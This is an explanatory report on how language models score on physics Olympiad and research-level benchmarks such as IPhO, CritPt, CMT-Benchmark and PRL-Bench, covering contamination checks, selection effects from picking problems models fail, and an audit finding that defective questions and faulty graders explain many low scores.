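The most reliable marks come from people who know the competition. In *Physics Supernova* (2025), human markers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 21.4 points on the IPhO 2025 theory paper. They gave 23.5 to an agent, a program that calls the same model repeatedly and lets it use tools. Zhao, Shi and colleagues recruited two Olympiad gold medallists as markers, who gave the model 24.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a useful case because Google released it in June 2025, a month before the exam, so the problems can't have been in its training data.

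The table collects theory scores on that paper, out of 30.

| Contestant or system | Access | Score | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | open-weight | 18.5 | language model |
| P1-235B | open-weight | 21.2 | language model |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, three tests | proprietary | 21.4, 22.7, 24.1 | people, language model, people |
| P1-235B in a multi-agent system | open-weight | 23.2 | language model |
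| Physics Supernova agent | proprietary | 23.5 | people |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | open-weight | 25.1 | language model |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | proprietary | 26.3 | language model |
| Top contestant | – | 29.2 | official markers |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | proprietary | 29.45 | language model |
| Huang's agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro | proprietary | 30.0 | person |

The three results for Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by up to 2.7 points. Some of the spread comes from randomness in the answers and from how each team presented the problems. Zhao, Shi and colleagues found that asking a model to answer one sub-question at a time, instead of solving the whole problem at once, raised the score in all 16 of their comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained about three points on an IPhO exam paper this way.

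Huang objects to automatic marking partly because HiPhO awards full marks for a correct final answer, even when a human examiner would deduct points for bad reasoning. Zhao, Shi and colleagues found that their LLM judges' totals for five models differed from the two medallists' by less than a point, but only after they gave the judges detailed marking instructions.

Agreement with the official solution is also a reliable measure only if that solution is correct. When Yeadon and colleagues gave LLM judges deliberately false reference solutions, the judges marked less accurately, which shows that they partly deferred to the reference. Human markers also disagree with each other. On 1,151 school and textbook questions, most of them worth only one or two marks, three human markers gave the same mark 76.7% of the time.

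### A perfect score on the 2025 paper

Huang's agent earned 30 out of 30 in each of five runs. For every sub-question in the second problem, it generated four solutions and then asked the model to compare them in pairs and write a corrected version. For the first and third problems, which required measurements from figures, the agent could write code to measure distances in the image, and it took the median of three readings.

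In one sub-question, a force pushes a mass further from its starting point. Five of the 20 initial solutions had the sign wrong, which made the force pull the mass back like a spring. In the next sub-question, another five of 20 added a minus sign while copying the previous, correct result. The agent corrected all of these mistakes in the comparing step. If these rates are typical, a single pass would get both parts right only about 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of the time. Huang suspects that the model tended to add the minus sign because it had seen so many spring-like forces in training.

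Two of Huang's decisions favoured the agent slightly. The official marking scheme gave 0.2 points for describing how a speed behaves at very small and very large distances, which the question had not asked for. Huang did not deduct these points when the description was missing. Huang also corrected errors in the official materials before running the agent, while the contestants worked with the originals.

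One of these errors concerned the mass M at the centre of a galaxy, which contestants had to find from a graph of orbital speed v against distance r. Outside the central region,

v = √(GM/r), so M = v²r/G,

and M should come out the same wherever they read the graph. The printed curve falls faster than 1/√r, which would require negative mass. A contestant who read a point near the centre accurately could get an answer outside the official 25% tolerance. The line in the marking scheme was worth only 0.1 points, so this hardly changes the comparison with the top contestant.

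Contamination is a more serious concern. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro seven months after the exam. The model's stated knowledge cutoff is January 2025, but Huang notes that developers can add newer material in later stages of training.

### The 2026 paper

The 2026 exam gives a way to check for contamination. Zhao, Shi and colleagues tested 14 models from the major developers on both the 2025 and 2026 theory papers. All 14 came out after the 2025 exam, and the newest dates from May 2026, two months before the 2026 exam. All 14 did better on the 2026 paper, and their average rose from 23.2 to 27.1 points. If memorized solutions were the main reason for high scores, the models should have done better on the 2025 paper.

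The check is imperfect because the 2026 exam may have been easier, and the study does not include human scores for it. Models that accept images also received the original figures in 2026, while in 2025 every model received written descriptions. Zhao, Shi and colleagues say they can't be sure which version of each model a service was running. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that memorization explains most of the models' success on Olympiad problems.

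Six models from five developers, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored exactly 29.75 on the 2026 paper. They all lost the same quarter of a point, which suggests a shared difficulty with one step or a quirk in its marking. The paper was too easy to show whether the best proprietary models were better than the best open-weight ones.

*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports full marks on the same exam paper, 30 out of 30, for a system that solves, reviews and verifies its work over several sessions. The system achieved this score with both OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3. Huawei announced a score of 28.6 for its assistant Xiaoyi, in a text that the Chinese news site Qianlong republished as *华为小艺在国际物理奥赛 IPhO 2026高分超出理论金牌线，展现硬核物理推理实力* (2026). According to Huawei, the assistant received the same theory problems as the contestants,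 and its answers were marked to the official standard. The text quotes the competition's secretariat as calling this the first successful participation of generative AI in the theory contest.

Models' scores still differ on harder exams, but not clearly according to whether their weights are open. On the 2025 European Physics Olympiad, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 22.5, the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 20.4, and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 13.3. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score of any model, 23.6, which is below the top contestant's 27.0.

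### How far the comparison can go

An Olympiad measures human performance much better than it measures any one model's, because hundreds of students sit the same paper, while a model's score rests on three problems. GPT-5.5 scored 22.1 on the 2025 IPhO paper and 29.75 on the 2026 one. Claude Opus 4.7's total varied by up to 2.5 points in repeated runs on the 2026 paper. A difference of one or two points between models on a single paper is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

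The time limit applies only to people. Contestants have an average of 100 minutes per problem, while a model can produce long solutions to every part, and an agent can produce several and choose among them. Zhao, Shi and colleagues also repeated a request up to five times when a model's answer was empty or incomplete. Students would probably score higher without a time limit, but we can't tell from the official results by how much. The limit matters least for the top contestant, who lost only 0.8 points in 2025, and probably matters more for students near the gold threshold. The models' advantage over an ordinary gold medallist is therefore less certain than their parity with the winner on the 2025 exam.

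## Research-level problems written by physicists

The best models now get almost full marks on many exam and Olympiad papers, so those papers show little about the models' limits. Since 2025, physicists have been writing harder problems based on their own research, and models score much lower on them. GPT-6 Astra, which solved 90.4% of the qualifying-exam problems without figures, solves about a third of the problems in the CritPt benchmark. The highest published score on the original version of CritPt is 35.7%. There are no matching scores for people, and at least one of these benchmarks was built by deliberately searching for problems that models would fail.

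### Why physicists wrote new problems

Besides contamination, another weakness of exam problems as a test of models is that the method is usually standard once the solver has recognised the type of problem. Textbook problems also give little information about whether models could help with the reasoning that physicists do in their own research, which is what Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) wanted to know in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*. The usual way to collect hard questions is to invite contributions from the public. Pan, Berg and colleagues (2025) argue in *CMT-Benchmark* that this doesn't work for a field as technical as condensed matter theory, because the necessary expertise is confined to small communities.

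Some problems in CritPt change a published result, as a follow-up project might. Others apply a known method to a system it doesn't obviously fit, and the rest fill in steps of a calculation that a paper left out. A solver can reach each answer from public knowledge but shouldn't be able to find it with a web search. The problems also avoid answers such as 0, ½ or π, which come up so often in physics that a model could guess them. A typical answer is a number with several decimal places or a complicated formula.

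Each problem's author already knows the answer, so these are not open research questions. The physicists who wrote CritPt compare its challenges to warm-up exercises that a supervisor might give a new graduate student. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) argues that the hardest part of physics is usually deciding which calculation is worth doing. In 1983 Robert Laughlin explained the fractional quantum Hall effect, a collective behaviour of electrons, by guessing the form of their joint wavefunction instead of calculating it directly. Whoever writes a benchmark problem has already made that kind of decision for the solver, so even a perfect score would leave a large part of research untested.

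### How CritPt works

More than 50 physicists from 30 institutions wrote CritPt's 71 challenges. The physicists include professors, postdocs and senior doctoral students. On average, a challenge took more than 40 hours of expert work. The challenges cover 11 areas of physics, and nearly half belong to more than one area. Condensed matter is the largest area, with 25 challenges. The physicists also split each challenge into two to four smaller questions, called checkpoints, for a total of 190.

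One challenge, on quantum error detection, is public with its full solution. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which noise easily disturbs. The challenge uses a code that spreads two qubits' worth of information over four physical qubits, so that two checks can detect many errors but not correct them. Each two-qubit operation has an error with probability p, and the 15 possible errors are equally likely. The solver must find the stored state's fidelity, which is the probability that it is correct, among runs with no detected error.

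One checkpoint uses a simple circuit that entangles the four qubits in two separate pairs, with one operation per pair. Three of the 15 errors leave an entangled pair unchanged. The other 12 fall into three groups of four, and errors in the same group have the same effect, so each group has probability

q = 4p/15.

A pair therefore escapes damage with probability 1 − 3q. If only one pair is damaged, the checks reveal it. They also reveal damage to both pairs unless the two errors come from the same group. The probability of such an undetected error is 3q². The runs that pass the checks are the undamaged ones and these undetected failures, so the fidelity is

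F = 1 − 3q² / ((1 − 3q)² + 3q²) = 1 − (16p²/75) / (1 − 8p/5 + 64p²/75),

which is the reference answer.

The full challenge has five operations instead of two, and a fifth qubit that helps to detect errors. An error in an early operation spreads through the later ones, so the solver has to keep track of every combination of errors. The answer is again 1 minus a fraction, but the numerator and denominator are now polynomials up to p⁵ with coefficients such as 32768/253125, which makes the formula too complicated to guess. If 1% of operations go wrong, the formula gives a 0.007% chance of an undetected wrong state.

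A model first writes its solution freely and then puts the final answer into a code template. A program checks that numerical answers match the reference within a tolerance that the problem's author chose, and it compares formulas by computer algebra. If a formula is too complicated for that, the model writes a Python function and the program runs it on test cases. If an answer has several parts, they must all be right.

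Zhu and colleagues keep the solutions to the other 70 challenges secret. Developers send answers to all 70 at once to a grading server, which returns only the overall score and accepts up to ten submissions per account per day. This makes it much harder for solutions to get into training data than with a public exam.

### Scores on CritPt since 2025

The table shows how the leading score has changed. The models worked without tools in the first test, and the newest result also comes from a model running without an agent program.

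| Date | Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 5.7 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 9.1 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 30.6 |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 |
| Late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 35.7 |

The first score is from Zhu and colleagues, who thought CritPt might stay difficult for new generations of models for a substantial time. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported the second, which came from the first independent test by Artificial Analysis. The third is from Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, which describes an agent system for physics. The fourth is from Sous, who adds that GPT-6 Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The newest is from Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, a public leaderboard on which three settings of Claude Fable 5.2 hold the top three places.

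If each model attempted each of the 70 challenges five times, as in the original paper, Claude Fable 5.2 was right on 125 of 350 attempts and GPT-5.5 Pro on 107, a difference equivalent to fewer than four challenges. The 95% margin of error on a score of 35.7% over 70 problems is up to 11 points, so the order of the leading models in 2026 is uncertain. The rise from 9.1% to 35.7% is well outside that margin.

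In the original test, GPT-5 scored 5.7% without tools, 10.6% when it could run code, and 12.6% when it could also search the web. Scores without tools therefore probably understate how useful the models would be to physicists.

GPT-5 solved 15.3% of the checkpoints when it had to build on its own earlier answers, and 20.0% when the team gave it the correct answer to each checkpoint before it tried the next. The small gain suggests that GPT-5 did badly mainly because most of the individual steps were too hard for it, rather than because early mistakes spoiled later ones.

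Open-weight models were far behind proprietary ones on CritPt in the last clear published comparison, where Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 8% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 30.6%. On qualifying-exam problems without figures, the best open-weight and proprietary models were only two points apart. Hugging Face raised Kimi K2.6's CritPt score to 21.4% by running it in the physics-intern agent system, where Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 31.4%. Moonshot has since released stronger models, so the gap may be smaller today. In the 2025 test, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.1%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.0%) and o3 (1.4%), but almost every model scored near zero.

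### CMT-Benchmark

Condensed matter theory explains how large numbers of interacting particles produce effects such as magnetism and superconductivity. Pan and colleagues collected 50 new problems in this field from an international panel of professors and postdocs. They asked for problems that the contributors would expect a strong graduate student or research assistant to answer correctly.

The benchmark has four types of answer: numbers, formulas, multiple choice and operator expressions. One numerical problem concerns magnetic atoms on a triangular grid. The solver must count the kinds of ripple in the magnetic pattern that take almost no energy to create, first when neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way and then when they tend to point in opposite ways. A model could guess the answers, 1 and 3, far more easily than the polynomials in the CritPt example. To discourage lucky guesses,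 most multiple-choice problems have more than five options, and several can be correct at once.

Operator expressions are harder to grade because the order of multiplication matters for operators in quantum mechanics, so AB and BA can be different. An ordinary computer-algebra check that substitutes numbers for symbols therefore fails. The team's program uses the rules of quantum mechanics to rewrite both the model's answer and the reference in a standard order, then compares them, with no partial credit.

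In 2025 the team tested 17 models, each with one attempt per problem. GPT-5 scored highest with 30%, followed by o3 with 26% and GPT-5-mini with 24%. The average was 11.4%. The two open-weight models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, scored 12% and 4%. Eighteen of the problems were solved by none of the models, and another eight by only one model each. All 17 models scored zero on variational Monte Carlo, a method for approximating the lowest-energy state of a quantum system, but judging by the published percentages, there were only two such problems.

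Some of the mistakes were basic. In one problem, a magnetic field had already removed the symmetry between up and down, but some models still predicted a transition that breaks this symmetry, as they would have for the textbook version without the field. Pan and colleagues found that small departures from textbook examples often led models to make mistakes like this.

By September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 61.0% in a test by Ansari and colleagues, before they corrected the benchmark. This score isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 30%, because it is an average over four attempts by a model that could use tools. Pan and colleagues had also put the problems online in 2025, so newer models may have trained on them. GPT-5.6 Sol could have scored 61.0% without solving any of the 18 problems that no earlier model had solved, since the other 32 make up 64% of the benchmark.

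### What selecting for failure does to a score

The contributors to CMT-Benchmark wrote their problems in a shared spreadsheet that could send a draft to four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used the results to remove ambiguities and make their problems harder. Once all four models had failed a problem, another contributor reviewed it.

This kind of selection lowers a model's score whatever its ability in the field. Suppose a model solves problem i with probability pᵢ on each attempt, and the authors keep the problem only if the model fails once. Its expected score on the problems they keep is

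Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ (1 − pᵢ).

A model that has a 90% chance of solving each of 50 draft problems and a 10% chance of solving each of another 50 would average 50%. If physicists kept only the drafts it failed, they would keep about five from the first group and 45 from the second, and the model would score 18% when it tried those again. If a second model of the same ability also had to fail, the score would drop to about 11%.

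The four models in the spreadsheet scored between 2% and 14% in the final test, about what this calculation predicts for models that had already failed every problem once. Because the same problems tend to be hard for different models, selecting problems that these four failed also lowers the scores of later or different models, though by less.

Selection can also distort a ranking. On CMT-Benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was in the spreadsheet, scored 14%, while o3, which was not, scored 26%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher than o3 on CritPt, which reports that it avoided choosing problems by how a particular model behaved. Selection may explain part of the 12-point gap on CMT-Benchmark. Another likely cause is that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes left its answer out of the box that the grading program checked.

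Keeping only the problems that models fail makes defective problems especially likely to survive, because a model almost never matches a wrong reference answer. Suppose 5 of 100 drafts have a wrong reference answer and the models solve 60% of the other 95. The filter would keep 38 sound problems and all five defective ones, raising the defective share from 5% to 12%. If the models solved 90% of the sound drafts, the share would rise to about 34%. Review by a second expert reduces the initial number of defects, but the problems that models still fail need more careful checking as models improve.

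Liu and colleagues, by contrast, used a model's responses to clarify the wording of QFT-Bench, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.7%. QFT-Bench and CMT-Benchmark differ in subject and level, so selection alone can't explain the 38-point difference between the two scores. But two sets of new problems by specialists can give very different impressions of the same model, partly because of how the specialists used models while writing them.

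The same issue affects the newest version of CritPt. CritPt v2 corrects errors and unclear statements in the 70 test problems. Artificial Analysis runs it with a code tool and no internet access. When the revision came out, seven leading models solved the same 30 problems in all five attempts, so each would have scored at least 43%, higher than any score on the original version.

Artificial Analysis then removed those 30 problems and uses the remaining 40, which it calls the hard subset, in its overall index of model ability. A model that solved 42 of the 70 problems, including all 30 that were removed, would score 60% on CritPt v2 and 30% on the hard subset. The hard subset is better for telling strong models apart, but quoting a score from it without naming the subset makes models look much weaker than they are.

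### Humanity's Last Exam and TPBench

Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 questions in many subjects, including physics. Experts around the world contributed them, and the organisers offered incentives for hard ones. Contributors therefore mostly looked for questions at the limit of what models could do, which is likely to lower scores in much the same way as the selection in CMT-Benchmark. The answers are multiple choice or short text, and grading is automatic. The comparison table in the PRL-Bench paper lists the questions as "graduate" level, below frontier research.

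Ansari and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the physics questions that have checkable answers and no images. It averaged 47.3% over four attempts, again before corrections, compared with 89.9% on qualifying-exam problems. Subject matter alone hardly explains such a large difference.

TPBench has 57 new problems in theoretical physics, mainly high-energy physics and cosmology, written by researchers. According to Pan and colleagues, grading combines automatic checks of the answers with marking against a rubric, a list of points that a good solution should contain. TPBench is close in size to CMT-Benchmark, so its margin of error is similarly wide, about 13 percentage points either way for a model that solves half of the problems.

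### PRL-Bench: tasks rebuilt from published papers

CritPt aimed to include only problems whose answers appeared in no paper. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRL-Bench*, started from published papers instead. They chose 100 that had appeared in *Physical Review Letters* between August 2025 and March 2026 and, with more than ten experts, turned each into a research task. The papers cover astrophysics, condensed matter, high-energy physics, quantum information and statistical physics. The team left out experimental work and anything that needed very large datasets, heavy computing or specialised simulation software.

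Each task has a scientific motivation, a precise goal and several subtasks, such as deriving a formula and then checking it numerically. The task doesn't specify a method. The subtasks depend on each other as little as possible, so that an early mistake doesn't ruin the rest. Models can run code but can't search the web, where they could find the original paper.

GPT-5 grades each response, giving points for correct final answers and for intermediate results listed in a rubric. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are averages over five attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with 44.3, followed by Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus with 40.1. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all scored between 37 and 38. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 came last with 33.9, about 10 points behind the best proprietary model. This gap is smaller than the one between GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 on CritPt.

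PRL-Bench gives partial credit, so a score of 44.3 doesn't mean that the model completed 44% of the tasks. The score would probably be lower under CritPt's all-or-nothing rule. PRL-Bench and CritPt scores therefore can't be ranked against each other, even though they look similar.

The team also sorted the models' mistakes by type. For most models, about half were a wrong choice of formula or physical model, and between 20% and 30% were calculation errors. For Claude Opus 4.6, however, about 64% of failures were incomplete or unsupported answers, often after it had restarted the same derivation several times. The tasks seem to test both knowledge of physics and the ability to organise a long piece of work.

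PRL-Bench has less protection against contamination than CritPt. Its tasks are public, and physicists usually post their papers online months before a journal publishes them. A model released in 2026 may have trained on some of the papers, though the team's revisions to the tasks make it harder to copy an answer. Contamination would raise the scores, so it can't explain why they are low.

### What "below expert" means without an expert score

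Zhu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models were far from solving new research problems at the level of a junior researcher. Pan and colleagues concluded that models could not yet work as research assistants. These two papers and the PRL-Bench paper compare models' answers with reference answers, and none of the three appears to report testing people on the same problems. Each team estimated the level of its own benchmark.

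A physicist who writes a problem would score 100% on it, having also written the reference answer. That score is as poor a human baseline as the original experts' 100% on GPQA Diamond. Expert reviewers approved the CritPt and CMT-Benchmark problems with the solutions in front of them. Following a derivation is much easier than finding it, so their approval doesn't show that a colleague could solve the problems unaided.

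A single physicist would also struggle with the range of topics. Suppose a condensed matter specialist could solve 80% of the CritPt challenges that involve condensed matter and 10% of the others. With 25 challenges in the first group and 46 in the second, the specialist would score

(25 × 0.8 + 46 × 0.1)/71 = 35%,

almost the same as Claude Fable 5.2. A panel with a specialist of this ability for every area would score 80%. These success rates are invented, but the GPQA results make a large difference between specialists and other physicists plausible. Depending on which comparison someone has in mind, the same 35.7% could be far below expert level or about equal to it.

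The time allowed would also matter. A graduate student who gets a problem like this from a supervisor may have days or weeks to work on it, with books, software and colleagues to consult. The same student would probably solve very few CritPt challenges in the 75 minutes that MIT allows for an exam question. If a specialist needed two working days for each challenge, a single attempt at all 70 would take 1,120 hours, more than four times as long as the 250-hour study of qualifying-exam problems described earlier. It would also need people from all 11 areas who had never seen the problems. These demands are probably the main reason why these benchmarks have no human score.

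## Physicists re-grade the benchmarks

In September 2026 a team of physicists and computer scientists, most of them at Yale, published an audit of six physics benchmarks. Ansari and colleagues examined 250 questions, drawn from four of the benchmarks, on which GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. The question or its reference answer was defective in 143 cases, the grader had rejected a correct answer in 95, and the model had made a mistake in only 12. After corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 32.3% to 87.5% on CritPt and from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark. The low scores on research-level problems were therefore due in large part to problems with the benchmarks, although the evidence for the corrected scores is much stronger on some benchmarks than on others.

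### How the audit worked

Sous, one of the project's three advisers, points out that physics looked on the leaderboards like one of the last fields where AI had not caught up with people. That didn't fit what physicists reported from using the models. Sous and a second adviser, Arman Cohan, also worked on the qualifying-exam benchmark PHYSICS, which was not among the six the team audited.

The audit covered only questions that are stated entirely in text and have a definite final answer. Three of the benchmarks draw on existing exercises and exams. UGPhysics has undergraduate problems, PRISM-Physics has more advanced ones, and PHYBench goes up to Olympiad level. The team took random samples of 100 questions each from UGPhysics and PRISM-Physics. Of PHYBench's 500 questions, it used the 100 with public solutions; it asked for the other solutions but didn't get them. The other three benchmarks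 contain new problems written by specialists. The team used the 202 text-only physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Physics) and all 50 questions of CMT-Benchmark. It covered 56 of CritPt's 70 test challenges because it didn't have enough experts for the other 14.

The team ran GPT-5.6-Sol on HLE-Physics, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics and reviewed only the questions it failed. The model had up to five attempts at each question on HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one on the other two. Physics PhD students then read the question, the reference answer, the model's response and a preliminary review by an AI system, and decided whether the error was in the response, the question or the reference answer. If the question or reference answer was defective, the team dropped the question.

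For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, one specialist reviewed each question, regardless of how the model had answered it. Reviewers had to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution. They repaired defective questions where they could, for example by adding a missing assumption, and the team excluded the rest. Reviewers could use AI tools but were responsible for checking the results.

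### What the reviewers found

The table shows the four benchmarks on which the team reviewed only failed questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Failed by GPT-5.6-Sol | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
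| Total | 502 | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Benchmark errors made up 57% of the failures, grader errors 38% and model errors 5%. The reviewers also found benchmark errors in 30 of the 50 CMT-Benchmark questions and 21 of the 56 CritPt challenges. Ansari and colleagues combine the two sets of results and conclude that benchmark errors account for 63% of all error cases. That figure mixes two kinds of count, because it includes defective CMT-Benchmark and CritPt questions even if the model answered them correctly.

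GPT-5.6-Sol scored 61.0% on CMT-Benchmark before the audit, equivalent to 30.5 of 50 questions. Only 20 questions had no benchmark error, so the model must have earned credit on at least 10 of the 30 defective ones. A strong model can often guess which convention or assumption the question's author intended.

At least 43% of the HLE-Physics questions and 60% of the CMT-Benchmark questions were defective, compared with 38% for CritPt. Contributors to HLE-Physics and CMT-Benchmark looked for questions that models would fail, which tends to keep defective ones. This could explain the higher defect rates, but the reviewers' standards could also have differed between benchmarks.

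### Three defective questions

One CritPt challenge is about the Kitaev honeycomb model, which describes magnetic atoms on a honeycomb grid. Each atom's spin interacts with three neighbours, through a different component of the spin for each. For a small grid with all three interaction strengths set to 1, solvers had to find the number of lowest-energy states, how many of them belong to a particular group (the flux-free sector), and their energy to three decimal places.

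The challenge did not write out the formula for the energy, and physicists use two conventions for it. Some describe a spin with Pauli matrices σ, whose possible values are +1 and −1. Others use spin operators S = σ/2, whose values are +½ and −½. Each term in the energy multiplies two spins, and

SᵢSⱼ = σᵢσⱼ/4,

so an interaction strength of 1 gives energies four times larger in one convention than in the other. The number of states is the same in both. But CritPt gives credit only if every part is right, so a model that chose the wrong convention would fail the whole challenge. The reviewer added the formula with Pauli matrices, which makes the answer unique and leaves the calculation as hard as before.

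In a PHYBench question the reference answer was simply wrong. Two spacecraft move at equal speeds relative to a medium that is itself flowing at an unknown velocity **u**. An outside observer measures the spacecraft's velocities, **v**₁ and **v**₂, and the solver must find the smallest possible value of u, taking relativity into account. If γ₁ and γ₂ are the usual relativistic factors, 1/√(1 − v²/c²), for the two measured speeds, equal speeds relative to the medium require

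γ₁(1 − **u**·**v**₁/c²) = γ₂(1 − **u**·**v**₂/c²).

Rearranging gives **u**·(γ₁**v**₁ − γ₂**v**₂) = c²(γ₁ − γ₂). The smallest **u** that satisfies this points along the vector in brackets, so

u = c²|γ₁ − γ₂| / |γ₁**v**₁ − γ₂**v**₂|.

GPT-5.6-Sol gave this answer. The reference answer was a long expression that always simplifies to zero, which can only be right if the two measured speeds are equal.

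Other questions needed more judgement. A multiple-choice question in CMT-Benchmark concerned the quantum Ising model, a simple model of a magnet with a sideways field h that competes with the magnetic order and a field g along the direction of the order. The reference answer was (a) and (c), and GPT-5.6-Sol chose (a) and (b). Option (b) was that a phase transition occurs at some finite h, which is true when g is zero. Option (c) was that the correlation between spins decays exponentially with distance when h = 10 and g = 1. This is false as written, because the field g tilts every spin slightly in the same direction, so distant spins remain correlated. The claim is true of the connected correlation, which subtracts this shared tilt.

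On a literal reading, the model's answer was right and the reference answer was wrong. The reviewer specified a one-dimensional chain, restricted (b) to g = 0 and changed (c) to the connected correlation. These changes made (a), (b) and (c) all correct, and GPT-5.6-Sol gave that answer on the repaired version.

### Correct answers that the graders rejected

PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which both use rule-based graders, produced 88 of the 95 grader errors. PHYBench's grader calculates an expression edit distance. It turns each formula into a tree, in which operations such as multiplication branch out to the numbers and symbols they act on. It then finds the cheapest way to turn the model's tree into the reference tree by adding, removing or replacing nodes, and divides the cost by the size of the reference tree:

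r = (cost of the changes) / (number of nodes in the reference tree).

The score out of 100 is

- 100 if r = 0,
- 60 − 100r if r is between 0 and 0.6,
- 0 if r is larger.

For example, one wrong number in a tree of ten nodes gives r = 0.1 and a score of 50. PHYBench also reports accuracy, which counts only answers that score 100. Ansari and colleagues used this stricter measure.

Under this formula, the score of zero for the rope problem described earlier looks odd. The reference tension was √6P/18 and the model's answer was P/(3√6), which are equal, so an algebra program that simplified both would award 100. Without simplification, each expression's tree has about six nodes and the two trees differ in two of them, which would give a score of roughly 27. The zero suggests that the program failed to parse the model's answer.

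On PRISM-Physics the differences in form were often trivial. One question was about a diver slowing down underwater, where the drag is bv². The model's answers matched the reference on all four parts, but the grader gave the model zero. For the depth, the model wrote x(t) = (m/b) ln(1 + (bV₀/m)t), and the reference had x = (m/b) ln(1 + bV₀t/m). The reviewer noted, "The two responses are identical."

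Graders like these also distorted comparisons between models. Before the audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5% on PHYBench, Claude Fable 5 scored 39.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 26.5%. After correction, all three scored between 87% and 91%. A reader of the original scores would have mistaken the 20-point gap between Gemini and GPT-5.6-Sol for a difference in physics ability, when it came from something like the way each model writes its formulas.

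### Scores before and after correction

To get the corrected scores, the team ran the models on the repaired or remaining questions, and an LLM judge graded the answers on all six benchmarks. The tables give mean@4 in percent before and after the corrections. The first table covers the benchmarks based on existing problems, which the models attempted without tools.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
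|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0 → 94.6 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 11.3 → 87.8 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 86.5 → 90.9 |

The second covers the problems that specialists wrote. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B are open-weight models. The original CritPt scores, published by Artificial Analysis, are averages over five attempts at all 70 challenges.

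| Model | Tools in the audit | HLE-Physics (202 → 116) | CMT-Benchmark (50 → 49) | CritPt (70 → 54) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | yes | 47.3 → 78.7 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 32.3 → 87.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | yes | 47.0 → 75.7 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 28.6 → 78.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | no | 41.0 → 64.9 | 50.5 → 78.1 | 17.7 → 54.6 |
| Kimi K3 | yes | 47.0 → 72.8 | 61.5 → 84.2 | 23.4 → 66.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | yes | 31.8 → 51.1 | 45.0 → 60.7 | 15.4 → 40.3 |
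| Qwen3.8-27B | no | 24.3 → 38.8 | 27.5 → 54.6 | 5.4 → 28.2 |

On CMT-Benchmark, Kimi K3 scores within about three points of both leading proprietary models, well within the margin of error on 49 questions. On CritPt it trails GPT-5.6-Sol by 21 points. The 95% margin on that difference is about 15 points, treating the scores as independent, so the lead is probably real. Correcting the benchmarks has raised every model's scores but has not closed the gap between proprietary and open-weight models on the hardest problems.

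Qwen3.8-27B's 28.2% is harder to interpret because it had no tools, while the models above 60% on CritPt could run code. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had no tools, and it scored 54.6%. This 26-point gap is a fairer comparison than the 59 points between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is still very large given that Qwen3.8-27B came within two points of GPT-5.6 Sol on qualifying-exam problems without figures. GLM-5.3-Flash scored only 40.3% with tools, so tools alone would probably not bring a small model level with the leaders.

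High scores on the corrected sets do not show that the models can do research. Ansari and colleagues also tested GPT-based agent systems on several open problems in theoretical physics. Systems of this kind had solved open problems in mathematics, but they made much less progress in physics and did not fully solve any of the problems.

### Where the increases came from

A corrected score can rise because the grader now accepts right answers, because the team repaired a question, or because the team removed questions the model had failed. Counting every excluded question as a failure rules out the last cause. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol solved 90.2% of the 87 remaining questions, or about 78 of the original 100, compared with 26.5 before the corrections. Most of that increase must come from better grading. The table shows the same calculation for each benchmark, in percent.

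| Benchmark | Original score | Excluded questions counted as failures | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5 | 78.5 | 90.2 |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0 | 70.0 | 94.6 |
| UGPhysics | 83.0 | 75.5 | 92.1 |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3 | 45.2 | 78.7 |
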